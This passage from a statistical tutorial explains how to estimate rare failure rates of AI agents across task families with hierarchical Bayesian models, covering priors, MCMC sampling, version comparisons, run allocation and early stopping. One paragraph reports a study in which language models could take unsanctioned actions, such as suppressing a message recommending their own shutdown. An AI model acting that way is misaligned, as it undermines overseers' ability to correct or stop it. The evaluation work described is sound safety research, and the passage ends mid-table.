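The table for outcome A gives the developer three answers, and nobody knows the right $s$ in advance. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) fixes it at two. That method uses public results and a few observed outcomes to predict whether an AI system will succeed on a benchmark, and a weak prior lets the observed outcomes quickly outweigh it. When failures are rare, there may be no incidents to outweigh the prior, so the developer has to learn $s$ from how the incidents are distributed over the families.

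For given $m$ and $s$, the probability of a family's count, averaged over all the failure rates it might have, is

$$P(y_j \mid m,s)=\binom{n_j}{y_j}\frac{B\big(ms+y_j,\ (1-m)s+n_j-y_j\big)}{B\big(ms,\ (1-m)s\big)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to one. Multiplying these probabilities over the 20 families shows how well each value of $s$ accounts for the whole table of counts. With $m$ at 0.3%, outcome A is about 35 times as probable at $s=5$ as at $s=1{,}000$. Outcome B, with its three incidents in three different families, is about 120 times as probable at $s=1{,}000$ as at $s=5$.

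**Empirical Bayes** picks the single value of $s$ that fits best and then treats it as known, which hides the uncertainty about $s$. In outcome A, maximum likelihood gives an $s$ of about 9, while the method of moments, which matches the observed variance between families, gives about 23. Both methods are reasonable, but the estimate for a clean family is 0.05% with the first and 0.10% with the second. The likelihood is also very flat. Every $s$ from 1 to 50 makes outcome A at least a third as probable as the best value does, and the estimate for a clean family changes by a factor of 25 over that range.

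In outcome B, empirical Bayes breaks down. The observed rates vary slightly less than we would expect from chance alone, so both methods put $s$ at infinity. The model then pools completely and gives every family a rate of exactly 0.3%, even though the data don't prove that the families are the same. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes the same collapse in a method for finding real improvements among many agent-generated artifacts. The method estimates the mean and strength of a shared beta prior by the method of moments, and on tasks where the artifacts had similar success rates, the estimated prior shrank to a single point. The paper avoids this by capping the strength at 100. For outcome B, the same cap would put families with one incident at 0.87% and clean families at 0.20%, while a cap of 300 would give 0.54% and 0.26%, so the estimates would depend heavily on the analyst's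 choice of cap.

The logistic-normal model has the same weakness. Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*, analysed three trials of a drug for children with liver transplants, in which a total of three patients developed a lymphatic disorder. The standard deviation of the drug's effect between trials was estimated as 0.00 by maximum likelihood and 0.33 by a Bayesian fit. But the prior for that standard deviation had a median of 0.34, so the data had hardly changed it. The Bayesian estimate better reflects the possibility that the drug's effect differs between trials, but it isn't evidence that it does.

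**Full Bayes** gives $m$ and $s$ their own priors and averages over all their plausible values. *More Agents, More Reliable?* does this for agent failures, with a beta prior on the mean and a gamma prior on the strength, both shared across subdomains. A reduced version with only three possible strengths shows the arithmetic. Hold $m$ at 0.3%, give $s=5$, $s=50$ and $s=1{,}000$ a third of the prior probability each, and multiply by the likelihoods:

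| | Probability of $s=5$ | $s=50$ | $s=1{,}000$ | Family with incidents | Clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 65% | 33% | 2% | 4.6% | 0.07% |
| Outcome B | 1% | 25% | 74% | 0.58% | 0.25% |

The last two columns are averages of the estimates at the three strengths, weighted by the probabilities to their left. Shrinkage is strong when three families have one incident each and weak when a single family has all three, and the analyst doesn't have to decide which result to believe. Under outcome B, there is still a 26% probability that families differ appreciably, which empirical Bayes would have set to zero.

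Equal thirds are themselves a prior, and with three incidents that choice still affects the answer. Empirical Bayes is a reasonable shortcut when there are hundreds of families and plenty of incidents, because the data then determine $s$ well and averaging changes little. The shortcut is least safe when the table is mostly zeros.

### Computing the posterior

For the beta-binomial model, the computation can be quite simple. The formula for $P(y_j \mid m,s)$ has already averaged over the 20 failure rates, which leaves two unknowns. The analyst can:

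1. lay a fine grid over plausible values of $m$ and $s$;
2. at each point, multiply the prior by the 20 family probabilities;
3. draw several thousand pairs ($m$, $s$) in proportion to the results;
4. for each pair, draw every $p_j$ from its beta posterior.

The draws for a family then describe its failure rate, including the uncertainty about $m$ and $s$. Any other quantity that depends on the rates can be computed within each draw. For example, the failure rate under a deployment mix is the weighted average of the family rates in each draw, and the variation in that average across draws shows its uncertainty.

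Larger models have too many unknowns for a grid, so analysts use **Markov chain Monte Carlo**. The Markov chain is a random walk through possible values of the unknowns, designed to spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Longjohn and colleagues fit their beta-binomial model this way, alternating between drawing the task success rates, which have beta distributions, and drawing the two beta parameters, which need a more general method. Most current software uses the No-U-Turn Sampler, which uses the slope of the posterior to make long, efficient moves.

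This sampler can fail on the logistic-normal model when incidents are rare. The families' log-odds can spread widely when $\tau$ is 2, but must all lie extremely close to $\mu$ when $\tau$ is 0.01. The posterior is therefore shaped like a funnel, and steps that suit the wide part are too long for the neck. A sampler that can't enter the neck misses the possibility that families hardly differ, and so overstates the heterogeneity. Plentiful data would rule out the neck or determine each family's rate precisely, but three incidents are too few to do either.

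The usual remedy is the **non-centred parameterisation**, which describes the same model in different coordinates:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_j)=\mu+\tau z_j, \qquad z_j \sim \text{Normal}(0,1).$$

Here $z_j$ is how many standard deviations family $j$ lies above or below the average. The sampler explores $z_j$, whose prior has the same width for every value of $\tau$, so the funnel largely disappears. Günhan and colleagues use this non-centred form in their code. The original, centred form causes the trouble with sparse data, although a sentence in their paper attributes it to the non-centred form. When every family has many incidents, the centred form often works better.

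Analysts then check that the chains have converged, meaning that they are sampling from the whole posterior and not just one corner of it. They start several chains from different points and compute $\hat R$, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be very close to 1. A divergence is a move on which the sampler's numerical approximation failed. Divergences often cluster in the neck of a funnel, so even a few are worth investigating. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would carry the same information as the chain's correlated draws. An upper 95% limit depends on the largest few percent of the draws, so it needs a larger effective sample than an average does.

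These checks show only that the computer has solved the model correctly. A badly chosen model can converge perfectly.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) aims to replace comparisons of bare averages, and tests that assume large samples, with hierarchical Bayesian models that still work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. One reason is cost, since a single agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute's package of the same name is a Python framework for this analysis that reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. Its documentation advises analysts to explore their data and propose candidate models before they use the package.

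The basic HiBayES model adds more levels to the non-centred logistic-normal model. Each language model has an average log-odds of success. Each domain, such as coding, departs from that average by a random amount, and each subdomain departs from its domain. The researchers set mildly informative priors at every level. By default they run four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 to 4,000 retained draws. They look for an $\hat R$ near 1.00, few or no divergences, and an effective sample size at least as large as the number of draws per chain.

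They demonstrate the method on three comparisons:

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet on coding and reasoning.** The data were 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The model estimated success at 47% and 84%. A plain average over items would lie close to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning items, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains.
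- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet against GPT-4o on four benchmarks.** The hierarchical model found differences on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Ordinary t-tests had found the same two.
- **Four language models on GAIA.** GAIA has 165 tasks for AI assistants, and the dataset had 11,650 attempts. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial version, with a separate success rate for each task, fitted these results better than a binomial version. It also showed that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

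The GAIA model combines the two standard models. A logit equation calculates the expected success rate from the language model, the difficulty and the reasoning effort. A beta distribution around that rate, with its own strength parameter, allows for further variation between tasks.

All of these examples are capability benchmarks, and the data are public, according to the summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*. The success rates in the first two comparisons are mostly between a third and 85%. At such rates every subdomain has hundreds of successes and failures, so the hierarchical and conventional results agree closely. The examples show that the software can handle nested data, but they don't test how well it estimates a rate of 0.3% from three incidents.

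Luettgau and colleagues treat two language models as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule would be risky with little data. Suppose an old agent has three incidents in 50 runs and a new one has none in ten. With flat priors, the new agent's interval runs from zero to about 24%, which contains the old agent's entire interval. The agents would count as equivalent only because the developer had tested the new one too little. Longjohn and colleagues warn against the related mistake of reading overlapping intervals as evidence of no difference, and recommend an interval for the difference itself.

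The institute has since used HiBayES to study misbehaviour. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models in 11 environments where each model could take unsanctioned actions, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting it down. The first environments typically produced no cases of misbehaviour, so the researchers modified them until cases appeared. Even then, many combinations of model and environment had none. They therefore don't offer the absolute rates as estimates of real-world risk. Their regression gives every combination its own baseline and pools only the effects of 12 features of the environment, such as an instruction to pursue a goal. The resulting odds ratios show how much each feature changes the odds of misbehaviour. A developer who has retrained an agent needs much the same regression.

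### Comparing two versions of an agent

Suppose the developer trains the agent further to reduce its failures and runs the new version on the same 20 families. Let $k$ stand for the version, with $x_k=-\tfrac12$ for the old one and $+\tfrac12$ for the new one. The extended logistic-normal model, which has the same form as the one Günhan and colleagues use for drug trials, is

$$y_{jk}\sim\text{Binomial}(n_{jk},p_{jk}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p_{jk})=\mu_j+\theta_jx_k, \qquad \theta_j\sim\text{Normal}(\theta,\omega).$$

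The baseline $\mu_j$ is the average log-odds of failure for the two versions in family $j$, and $\theta_j$ is the change in log-odds from old to new. The average change across families is $\theta$, and $\omega$ measures how much the change varies between families. It can vary because training may fix one kind of failure but not another. When failures are rare, the odds ratio $e^{\theta}$ is almost the same as the ratio of failure rates, so $\theta=-0.69$ means the new version fails about half as often as the old one.

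A simpler approach compares the versions without pooling families. *AgentAssay* (2026), a regression-testing method for agents, gives each version's pass rate its own beta posterior and computes the probability that the new rate is lower than the old one by more than a chosen margin. It returns "inconclusive" if that probability is neither high nor low. If the new version passes all 50 of its runs in the failing family of outcome A, the probability that it fails less often than the old version is 94%, assuming flat priors and no margin.

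That figure is too optimistic if the developer looked at this family because it had failed. Some of the three incidents were probably bad luck, so even an unchanged agent would tend to do better the second time. Its chance of passing 50 new runs would be 6% with flat priors, but 27% with the pooled prior at $m=0.3\%$ and $s=50$. Järviniemi and colleagues warn of the same regression to the mean when researchers adjust a test until it produces misbehaviour and then remove one feature. To limit this effect, they tried out their adjustments on randomly chosen settings and language models. The developer can pool the families, or rerun the old version alongside the new one.

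### Families that are clean in both versions

Most families will have no incidents in either version, and these families provide very little information about the ratio of failure rates. Let $r$ be the new version's rate divided by the old version's, and suppose both versions get the same number of runs. If failures are rare, each incident in a family comes from the new version with probability $r/(1+r)$, whatever the family's overall rate. The evidence about $r$ is therefore how a family's incidents divide between the versions, which is missing when there are no incidents.

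The probability of a clean result leads to the same conclusion. The chance of 50 clean runs from each version is about 95% both when the old version fails in 0.1% of runs and the new one fails a tenth as often, and when the old version fails in 0.01% of runs and the new one fails ten times as often.

Suppose the old version produces outcome A and the new one has a single incident, in the same family. The best estimate of the ratio is 1/3. An exact 95% interval based on the split of the four incidents runs from 0.006 to about 4, so the new version could be far safer or several times worse. The other 19 families add 1,900 clean runs but don't change that interval. They do help estimate absolute rates, and the developer can still report that both versions rarely fail in those families.

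Medical researchers have long disputed whether clean families hold any information about the ratio. *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) traces the dispute to a 2007 analysis of 48 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia. In 25 of those trials, nobody in either group died of cardiovascular disease, and the 2007 method effectively discarded them. That is correct if we look only at how the events split between groups, because the likelihood from an eventless trial is then constant. Chen and colleagues argue that a full analysis can get some information from these trials, because a trial's size also limits how high the two rates could be. In their simulations, the eventless trials did affect the result.

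If the developer already knew that the old version fails in 5% of runs in some family, 50 runs of the new version without a failure would be good evidence of improvement. A hierarchical model can provide a weaker form of that knowledge by pooling the baselines $\mu_j$ across families. But the extra information about the ratio then comes from assumptions about the baselines, and Chen and colleagues note that Bayesian answers for such data are very sensitive to the prior.

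### What simulations show

Günhan and colleagues tested their two-group model on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. Each dataset contained two, three or five trials, with event rates of 0.5% to 5% in the control group and moderate variation in the effect between trials. They combined these three trial counts with 13 true effects, from a large reduction in events to a large increase, and generated 10,000 datasets for each of the 39 scenarios. They compared maximum likelihood with two Bayesian fits. One used a prior that placed almost no limit on the average effect, and the other used a weakly informative prior that gave 95% probability to odds ratios between 1/250 and 250.

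Maximum likelihood gave heavily biased estimates and often failed to converge when the treatment had no effect or reduced events, which are the cases with the most zeros. It also underestimated the variation between trials, while the Bayesian fits overestimated it slightly. The weakly informative prior gave shorter intervals than either alternative, and its intervals contained the true effect at least 95% of the time in every scenario except the most extreme reduction. It tended to understate reductions in events, which is a cautious error for a developer hoping to show that training made an agent safer.

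Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026) ran a similar test of the beta-binomial model in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, simulating 12 scenarios with 10,000 meta-analyses each. The typical meta-analysis had three trials in half of the scenarios and nine in the other half, and the control group's event rate was 1%, 2% or 5%. At the 1% rate, 36% to 40% of the trials had no events in either group. The researchers generated the data from a normal random-effects model, so the beta-binomial models had no built-in advantage.

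They compared three ways of extending the beta-binomial model to two groups. The standard version pools each group over all the trials and then compares the two averages, so it doesn't use the information about which treated patients and controls came from the same trial. Their new version keeps the groups paired by trial. A third makes the same assumptions about the beta distributions as the new version but leaves out the pairing. All three gave broadly similar results. The models converged in about 88% to 95% of runs, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect between 90% and 97% of the time. The standard version's intervals did so least often when there were few trials and a 1% event rate. With about three trials, no method had much power to detect a real effect. A conventional method, which adds a small correction to zero counts and drops trials with no events, had the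 most bias and very low power.

The pairing mattered mainly when trials had very different sizes. In one simulated set of six small trials and one large one, the third version of the model produced an absurd log odds ratio of about $4\times10^{14}$, while the version that keeps pairs together gave −0.29. Agent developers can avoid much of this problem by running the old and new agents equally often in every family. If the new agent ran mostly in easy families, the easier mix could look like an improvement in a model that ignores the pairing.

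Both studies support modelling the zeros directly rather than correcting or discarding them. But their lowest event rates are 0.5% and 1%, above the 0.3% average in outcomes A and B. They also measure how well a model recovers the average treatment effect, not how well it estimates the results of individual trials, which correspond to the failure rates of single families.

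## What zero incidents show, and where to spend more runs

In outcomes A and B, the model could estimate the prior strength $s$ from how the three incidents were spread among the families. In outcome C, all 1,000 runs are clean, so the developer has no sign of whether the 20 families are alike. The runs count as 1,000 independent ones if all the families share one failure rate, which puts the upper bound on that rate at 0.3%, but they count as far fewer if the families differ greatly.

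### How many independent runs a clean table is worth

The beta-binomial model gives the number directly if we treat $s$ as known. Start with one family, whose expected failure rate before any run is $m$. After $i$ clean runs, its expected rate has fallen to $ms/(s+i)$, so the next run is clean with probability $1-ms/(s+i)$. The probability that all $n$ runs are clean is the product of these terms:

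$$P(\text{no incidents in one family})=\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{ms}{s+i}\right).$$

When $m$ is small, the logarithm of each term is close to $-ms/(s+i)$, and the sum of $1/(s+i)$ over the $n$ runs is close to $\ln\big((s+n)/s\big)$. For $K$ families with $n$ runs each, this gives

$$P(\text{no incidents at all})\approx\left(\frac{s}{s+n}\right)^{Kms}.$$

If $N$ runs were independent and each failed with probability $m$, they would all be clean with probability $(1-m)^N$, or about $e^{-mN}$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent runs:

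$$N_{\text{eff}}=K\,s\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{n}{s}\right).$$

The 95% upper bound on $m$ is then about $3/N_{\text{eff}}$, by the same rule of three that applies to a single family. For outcome C:

| Prior strength $s$ | Effective runs | Upper bound on the average rate | Expected rate in a new family | Expected rate in each tested family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 976 | 0.31% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
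| 50 | 693 | 0.43% | 0.14% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 240 | 1.25% | 0.42% | 0.04% |

The average rate here is the mean of the population distribution, which also covers untested families. The last two columns, which assume a flat prior for $m$, move in opposite directions. If families differ greatly, 50 clean runs are good evidence that a particular family is one of the safe ones, but weak evidence about an untested family. A developer who will use the agent only in the 20 tested families can therefore read outcome C more favourably than one who plans to use the agent for new kinds of task.

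The formula slightly overstates the bound because it replaces a sum with a logarithm. At $s=5$, the exact sum gives 249 effective runs and a bound of 1.20%. The gap widens at smaller values of $s$. As $s$ approaches zero, every family either always fails or never does, so one run is enough to show which, and the exact count approaches one effective run per family.

The rough correction for correlated runs, which divides their number by $1+(n-1)\rho$, gives a much worse answer here. In the beta-binomial model, two runs of the same family have a correlation of $1/(s+1)$, or 0.17 when $s=5$, which would leave only 109 effective runs and a bound of 2.7%. The correction applies to the variance of an average, which a few families with many incidents can dominate, whereas the formula above gives the probability of seeing no incidents. Kaur calls the correction factor a first-order heuristic and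 recommends a beta-binomial model for correlated prompts.

### Why a clean table leaves the heterogeneity unknown

The probability of a clean table depends on $m$ and $s$ only through the product $mN_{\text{eff}}$, so a higher average rate can always offset a smaller $s$. For example, Outcome C has a probability of 38% if the average rate is 0.10% and $s$ is 1,000, if the average is 0.14% and $s$ is 50, or if the average is 0.41% and $s$ is 5. If the average rate is zero, a clean table is certain whatever $s$ is. More clean runs would lower the plausible average rates but still leave $s$ unknown.

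Software will nevertheless report a posterior for $s$ that may look informative. With equal prior probabilities for $s=5$, $s=50$ and $s=1{,}000$, as before, and a flat prior for $m$, the posterior probabilities after outcome C are 63%, 22% and 15%. This apparent evidence that families differ greatly comes from the flat prior, which includes average rates of 1% and more. At such rates, zero incidents are much more likely if the risk is concentrated in a few families. If the prior allows only average rates below 0.01%, all three probabilities stay between 33% and 34%.

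The developer therefore needs evidence about $s$ from outside the table, such as results from an earlier version of the agent that did fail. Without it, an accurate summary of outcome C has to give the whole range of bounds, from 0.31% to 1.25%, and the value of $s$ used for each.

### More families or more runs

The derivation also implies that after $n$ clean runs in a family, one more clean run counts as $s/(s+n)$ of an independent run. The first run in a new family always counts fully. At $s=5$, the sixth counts as half a run and the fifty-first as one eleventh. The table compares the upper bounds that four designs would give if every run were clean.

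| Design | Total runs | $s=1{,}000$ | $s=50$ | $s=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 families, 50 runs each | 1,000 | 0.31% | 0.43% | 1.25% |
| 20 families, 100 runs each | 2,000 | 0.16% | 0.27% | 0.98% |
| 40 families, 50 runs each | 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.22% | 0.62% |
| 100 families, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.33% | 0.55% |

At $s=5$, spreading the original 1,000 runs over 100 families tightens the bound more than doubling the budget in either of the other ways. At $s=1{,}000$, the spread design is no worse than the original. Adding families therefore protects a developer who doesn't know $s$ if the families differ, without losing precision if they turn out to be alike.

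The cost is in building the families. Someone has to write the scenarios, set up the tools and starting states, and check that the grader works on them. Let $C$ be the cost of a new family, measured in runs. Maximising $N_{\text{eff}}$ for a fixed total budget gives the best number of runs per family as the solution of

$$\frac{C+n}{s+n}=\ln\!\left(1+\frac{n}{s}\right).$$

With $s=5$, ten runs per family are best when adding a new family uses about as much of the budget as six or seven runs, and 50 are best when it uses as much as about 80 runs. If families are more alike, with $s=50$, then 50 runs per family are already best when a new family uses as much as about 19 runs. Near-copies of existing families may be easy to write, but they add less information than the formula implies, because it assumes that each new family is a fresh draw from the population distribution.

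*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analyzes a similar trade-off for coding benchmarks, where the goal is a precise average score. The best number of runs per problem is 0.53 times the square root of the cost of a new problem, again measured in runs, so a cost of 88 gives five runs. The factor 0.53 is the square root of 0.28, the ratio of the variance within problems to the variance between them. In a beta-binomial model that ratio is $s$, so those problems differ from one another far more than families with $s=5$ do. With a ratio of 5, the rule would give 21 runs.

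Another reason to repeat runs, besides precision, is that one run per problem gives no estimate of how much the problems differ, as *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* points out. For rare incidents, the extreme case is a suite of 1,000 families with one run each. This suite gives the best possible bound, 0.30%, whatever $s$ is, but no family could have more than one incident, so the developer could not tell outcome A from outcome B. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point with 880 coding tasks and five planned runs of each. If the five results always agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but one run can't show whether they would agree. The paper's method therefore uses part of its run budget for repeats.

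In a small pilot, two or three runs on half of the coding problems were enough to estimate the correlation between runs in the other half with a mean error of about 0.1. But a developer with a 0.3% incident rate would learn almost nothing from a pilot of that size, because most such pilots would contain no incidents.

Repeated runs also matter when the decision concerns one family. A family that fails in 6% of runs has a 95% chance of at least one incident in 50 runs, but only a 46% chance in ten. Ten clean runs on their own leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. With $s=5$, the expected rate in each tested family after an all-clean result is 0.06% in the 100-family design and 0.04% in the original. The developer therefore learns more about the population from the 100-family design, but less about each family in it. A sensible plan is to start with many families and about ten runs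 in each, then add runs where a family has had an incident or where a single failure would be especially harmful.

### Limits on what repetition can fix

Repeating the same tasks soon adds little precision when the tasks differ. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 400 runs of 20 tasks, with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to $s=2$. The correct standard error was 0.073, but counting every repeat as a new task gave 0.025. Based on the correct figure, the 400 runs are equivalent to about 47 independent ones. Noise between runs of the same task contributes only 0.020 to that figure, so even unlimited repeats would lower it only to about 0.071. The researchers add that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

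New tasks also help only up to a point if they vary just one of the factors that affect the result. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 agent runs from nine benchmarks, covering 54 language models and 13 scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and tracks its progress). The paper fitted a Bayesian logistic model with separate terms for language models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations. It then used the fitted model to calculate reliability, the share of the variation in language models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them.

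Adding infinitely many similar tasks to a benchmark would raise this reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark covers only two or three scaffolds, and some models do better with one scaffold than another, so more tasks would only measure the advantages a model happens to get from those scaffolds more precisely. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests costs more than $47,000, but the researchers estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144.

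These results are about ranking models by success, so the numbers don't carry over to failure rates. The scaffold problem is also smaller for a developer who will release one agent with one fixed scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, already have a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. The form of the calculation does carry over. Each source of variation shrinks only when the test includes more examples of that source, so more runs of the same kind don't reduce the others. The calculation also assumes that a new benchmark requires no resources to set up, which is seldom true of a new family of agent scenarios.

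### Choosing the next run as results come in

A developer can also decide where to spend runs during the test. The classical method for estimating the average failure rate over a fixed set of families is Neyman allocation, which gives each family runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. In outcome A, the estimated failure rates were 4.6% for the failing family and 0.07% for each clean one, so the failing family should get about eight times as many runs as each of the others. The developer doesn't know these standard deviations in advance. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate them from a first batch of runs, then divides the remaining runs, giving every task at least one more. In outcome C, all the families would look the same after the first batch, so the method would have no basis for giving any of them extra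 runs.

If the aim is to find failures, potential damage should also count when choosing what to run. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible failure rate for each scenario from the current posterior and uses the draws to choose the next run. The method also accounts for a fixed impact score for each scenario and for features known before the run. In a replay of 824 recorded runs of 70 airline customer-service scenarios, a budget of 50 runs found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, compared with 25% when every scenario got an equal share. The advantage shrank as the budget approached the total number of recorded runs, and the scenario features helped mainly when the budget was small.

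The raw incident rate from such a test is too high because the method assigns more runs to scenarios that fail. A hierarchical model avoids most of this distortion because it compares each family's incidents with the number of runs in that family. It has to include every run, even the clean ones at the start.

### Stopping early

Checking results during the test can invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. Suppose a developer wants a 95% upper bound of 1%. The agent passes if it has no incidents in 299 runs. If it has had one by then, the developer continues to 473 runs and passes the agent if there are no more. If the total reaches two, the developer continues to 628 runs and passes the agent if there is no third. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% should pass only 5% of the time, but with these three chances it passes about 9% of the time.

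A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the stopping plan. If the prior was fixed in advance, one incident in 473 runs gives the same posterior whether the developer planned 473 runs or decided during testing to stop there. That makes it easier to stop early, but it doesn't guarantee that stopping early will rarely produce misleading results.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a package from the UK AI Security Institute that builds on this property. It fits a logistic-normal model to each group of test items during the evaluation, and stops testing a group when the credible interval for its average score is narrow enough. It can also stop repeating a single item, or stop when further runs barely narrow the interval.

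Pilditch tested the optstop package in nine settings, covering three types of score at low, middle and high performance. Nearly every setting had 2,000 planned runs. He completed them all and then checked where optstop would have stopped. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, with a mean of 81%. The scores at those stopping points differed from the scores for all the runs by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

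Those errors are small for a capability score but large for rare incidents, since an error of 0.006 is 0.6 percentage points, twice the average failure rate in outcomes A and B. The lowest success rate among the pass-or-fail settings was about 5%. The required interval width was five percentage points, which about 70 runs without an incident would achieve for a single rate with a flat prior.

Pilditch recognises the danger and includes a safeguard that by default multiplies the interval's width by five when estimated performance is below 1%. In a simulation with 2,000 available runs and a true rate of 0.65%, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued for 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But this simulation applied the safeguard to all estimates below 10%. Under the default limit of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it.

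A developer who wants to use optstop for incidents would have to change several settings. An incident has to count as 1 and a clean run as 0, because the safeguard works only for scores near zero and would stay off if clean runs counted as successes. The package also keeps every item's estimated rate above 0.25%, so it can't support a claim that the average is 0.1%. Finally, the developer should replace a stopping rule based only on interval width with one based on the decision, such as stopping only when the upper limit is below the highest failure rate they would accept.

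The intervals may also be too narrow. In a separate simulation with fixed numbers of runs and true averages from 10% to 90%, the model's 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time, and a beta-binomial model did no better.

Some methods instead provide bounds that remain valid however often the tester looks at the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops one for the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen. It tests the bound on sessions drawn at random from 4,961 recorded coding sessions, so the true probability is known at every step and can be compared with the bound. Such a bound covers new failures in the population the tester samples from, but not in kinds of scenario the tester never included.

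### When the harm is very rare

Neither a better allocation of runs nor a better stopping rule helps much with the rarest harms. Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by how much it should change someone's beliefs. For example, a clean result in 520 runs is 0.77 times as probable if the agent causes harm in 0.1% of runs as it is if the rate is 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should give the higher one a probability of about 44% afterward.

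Kaur's calculation assumes approximately independent trials. In outcome C, 1,000 independent clean runs would lower that probability from 50% to 38%. If the families differ as much as $s=5$ implies, the 240 effective runs lower it only to 47%, and the hypotheses are then about the average rate across families. Kaur acknowledges that benchmark prompts often come from a few templates and that this clustering always makes a clean result less informative.

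A developer needs 4,602 independent clean runs to cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten when that rate is 0.1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. With $s=5$ and 50 runs per family, matching 4,602 independent runs would take about 384 families and 19,200 runs. Kaur also calculates that if the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 independent clean runs can't halve the odds. For harms that rare, she argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

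One alternative is a test that a dangerous agent is much more likely to fail than an acceptable one. Suppose an expert's campaign of attacks elicits the harm from 90% of dangerous agents and 10% of acceptable ones. A single campaign that finds no harm would cut the odds that the agent is dangerous by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take roughly 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. Those percentages are Kaur's illustration, not measurements. To use such a figure, the developer must try the same campaign on an agent known to be dangerous and on one known to be acceptable. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the earlier replies.

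## Choosing priors and testing how much they decide

A fully Bayesian fit needs one prior for the average failure rate ($m$ or $\mu$) and another for the heterogeneity ($s$ or $\tau$). Choosing them separately helps because a developer may know roughly how often earlier agents failed but have no idea whether the failures will cluster in a few families. A test with few incidents also gives much more information about the average than about the clustering. In outcome C, any answer about heterogeneity comes entirely from the priors.

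Few people have intuitions about a standard deviation on the log-odds scale, so the analyst should translate each prior into the failure rates it implies, which someone who knows the agent can judge.

### The average rate

A common default prior for log-odds is Normal(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It puts 95% of its probability on log-odds between −1.96 and 1.96, which correspond to rates of 12% and 88%. That range is reasonable for exam scores, but an agent that fails in 0.3% of runs has log-odds of −5.8, almost six standard deviations from the mean.

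Such a prior can distort the result of 1,000 runs. If all 20 families share one rate, only the prior on the average matters. After three incidents, the most probable log-odds then correspond to a rate of 0.78%, more than twice the observed 0.3%. After outcome C, with no incidents, they correspond to 0.52%, although the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%. These errors are cautious, but they can hide an improvement. An agent that went from three incidents to none would appear to have lowered its failure rate by only a third.

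A prior centred on rare failures avoids this. Normal(−6, 1.5) has a median of 0.25% and puts 95% of its probability between 0.013% and 4.5%. With this prior, the same two calculations give 0.29% and 0.06%.

In the beta-binomial model, the analyst can put a beta prior directly on $m$. Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1% and 95% of its probability below 3%. Beta(1, 999) has a mean of 0.1% and 95% of its probability below 0.3%. A flat prior becomes Beta(1, 999) after 998 clean, independent runs, so starting with Beta(1, 999) counts for about as much as the whole test. Developers should start with it only if they have equally strong evidence from elsewhere.

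In the logistic-normal model, $\mu$ sets the median failure rate across families, not the average. When failures are rare, the average is about $e^{\tau^2/2}$ times the median, which is 1.6 times when $\tau=1$ and 7.4 times when $\tau=2$. A wider prior on $\tau$ therefore also raises the average rate the model assumes before the test, so that average needs checking too.

### The heterogeneity

A half-normal prior is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. A half-Cauchy prior is similar near zero but has a much heavier tail. The table below expresses four priors on $\tau$ in terms of odds. When $\tau$ equals the value in the second column, 95% of families have odds within the third column's factor of the typical odds.

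| Prior on $\tau$ | Value that $\tau$ exceeds with 5% probability | Factor containing 95% of families at that value | Chance that a family fails in over 6% of runs, if the typical one fails in 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfNormal(0.1) | 0.20 | 1.5 | practically zero |
| HalfNormal(0.5) | 0.98 | 6.8 | 0.03% |
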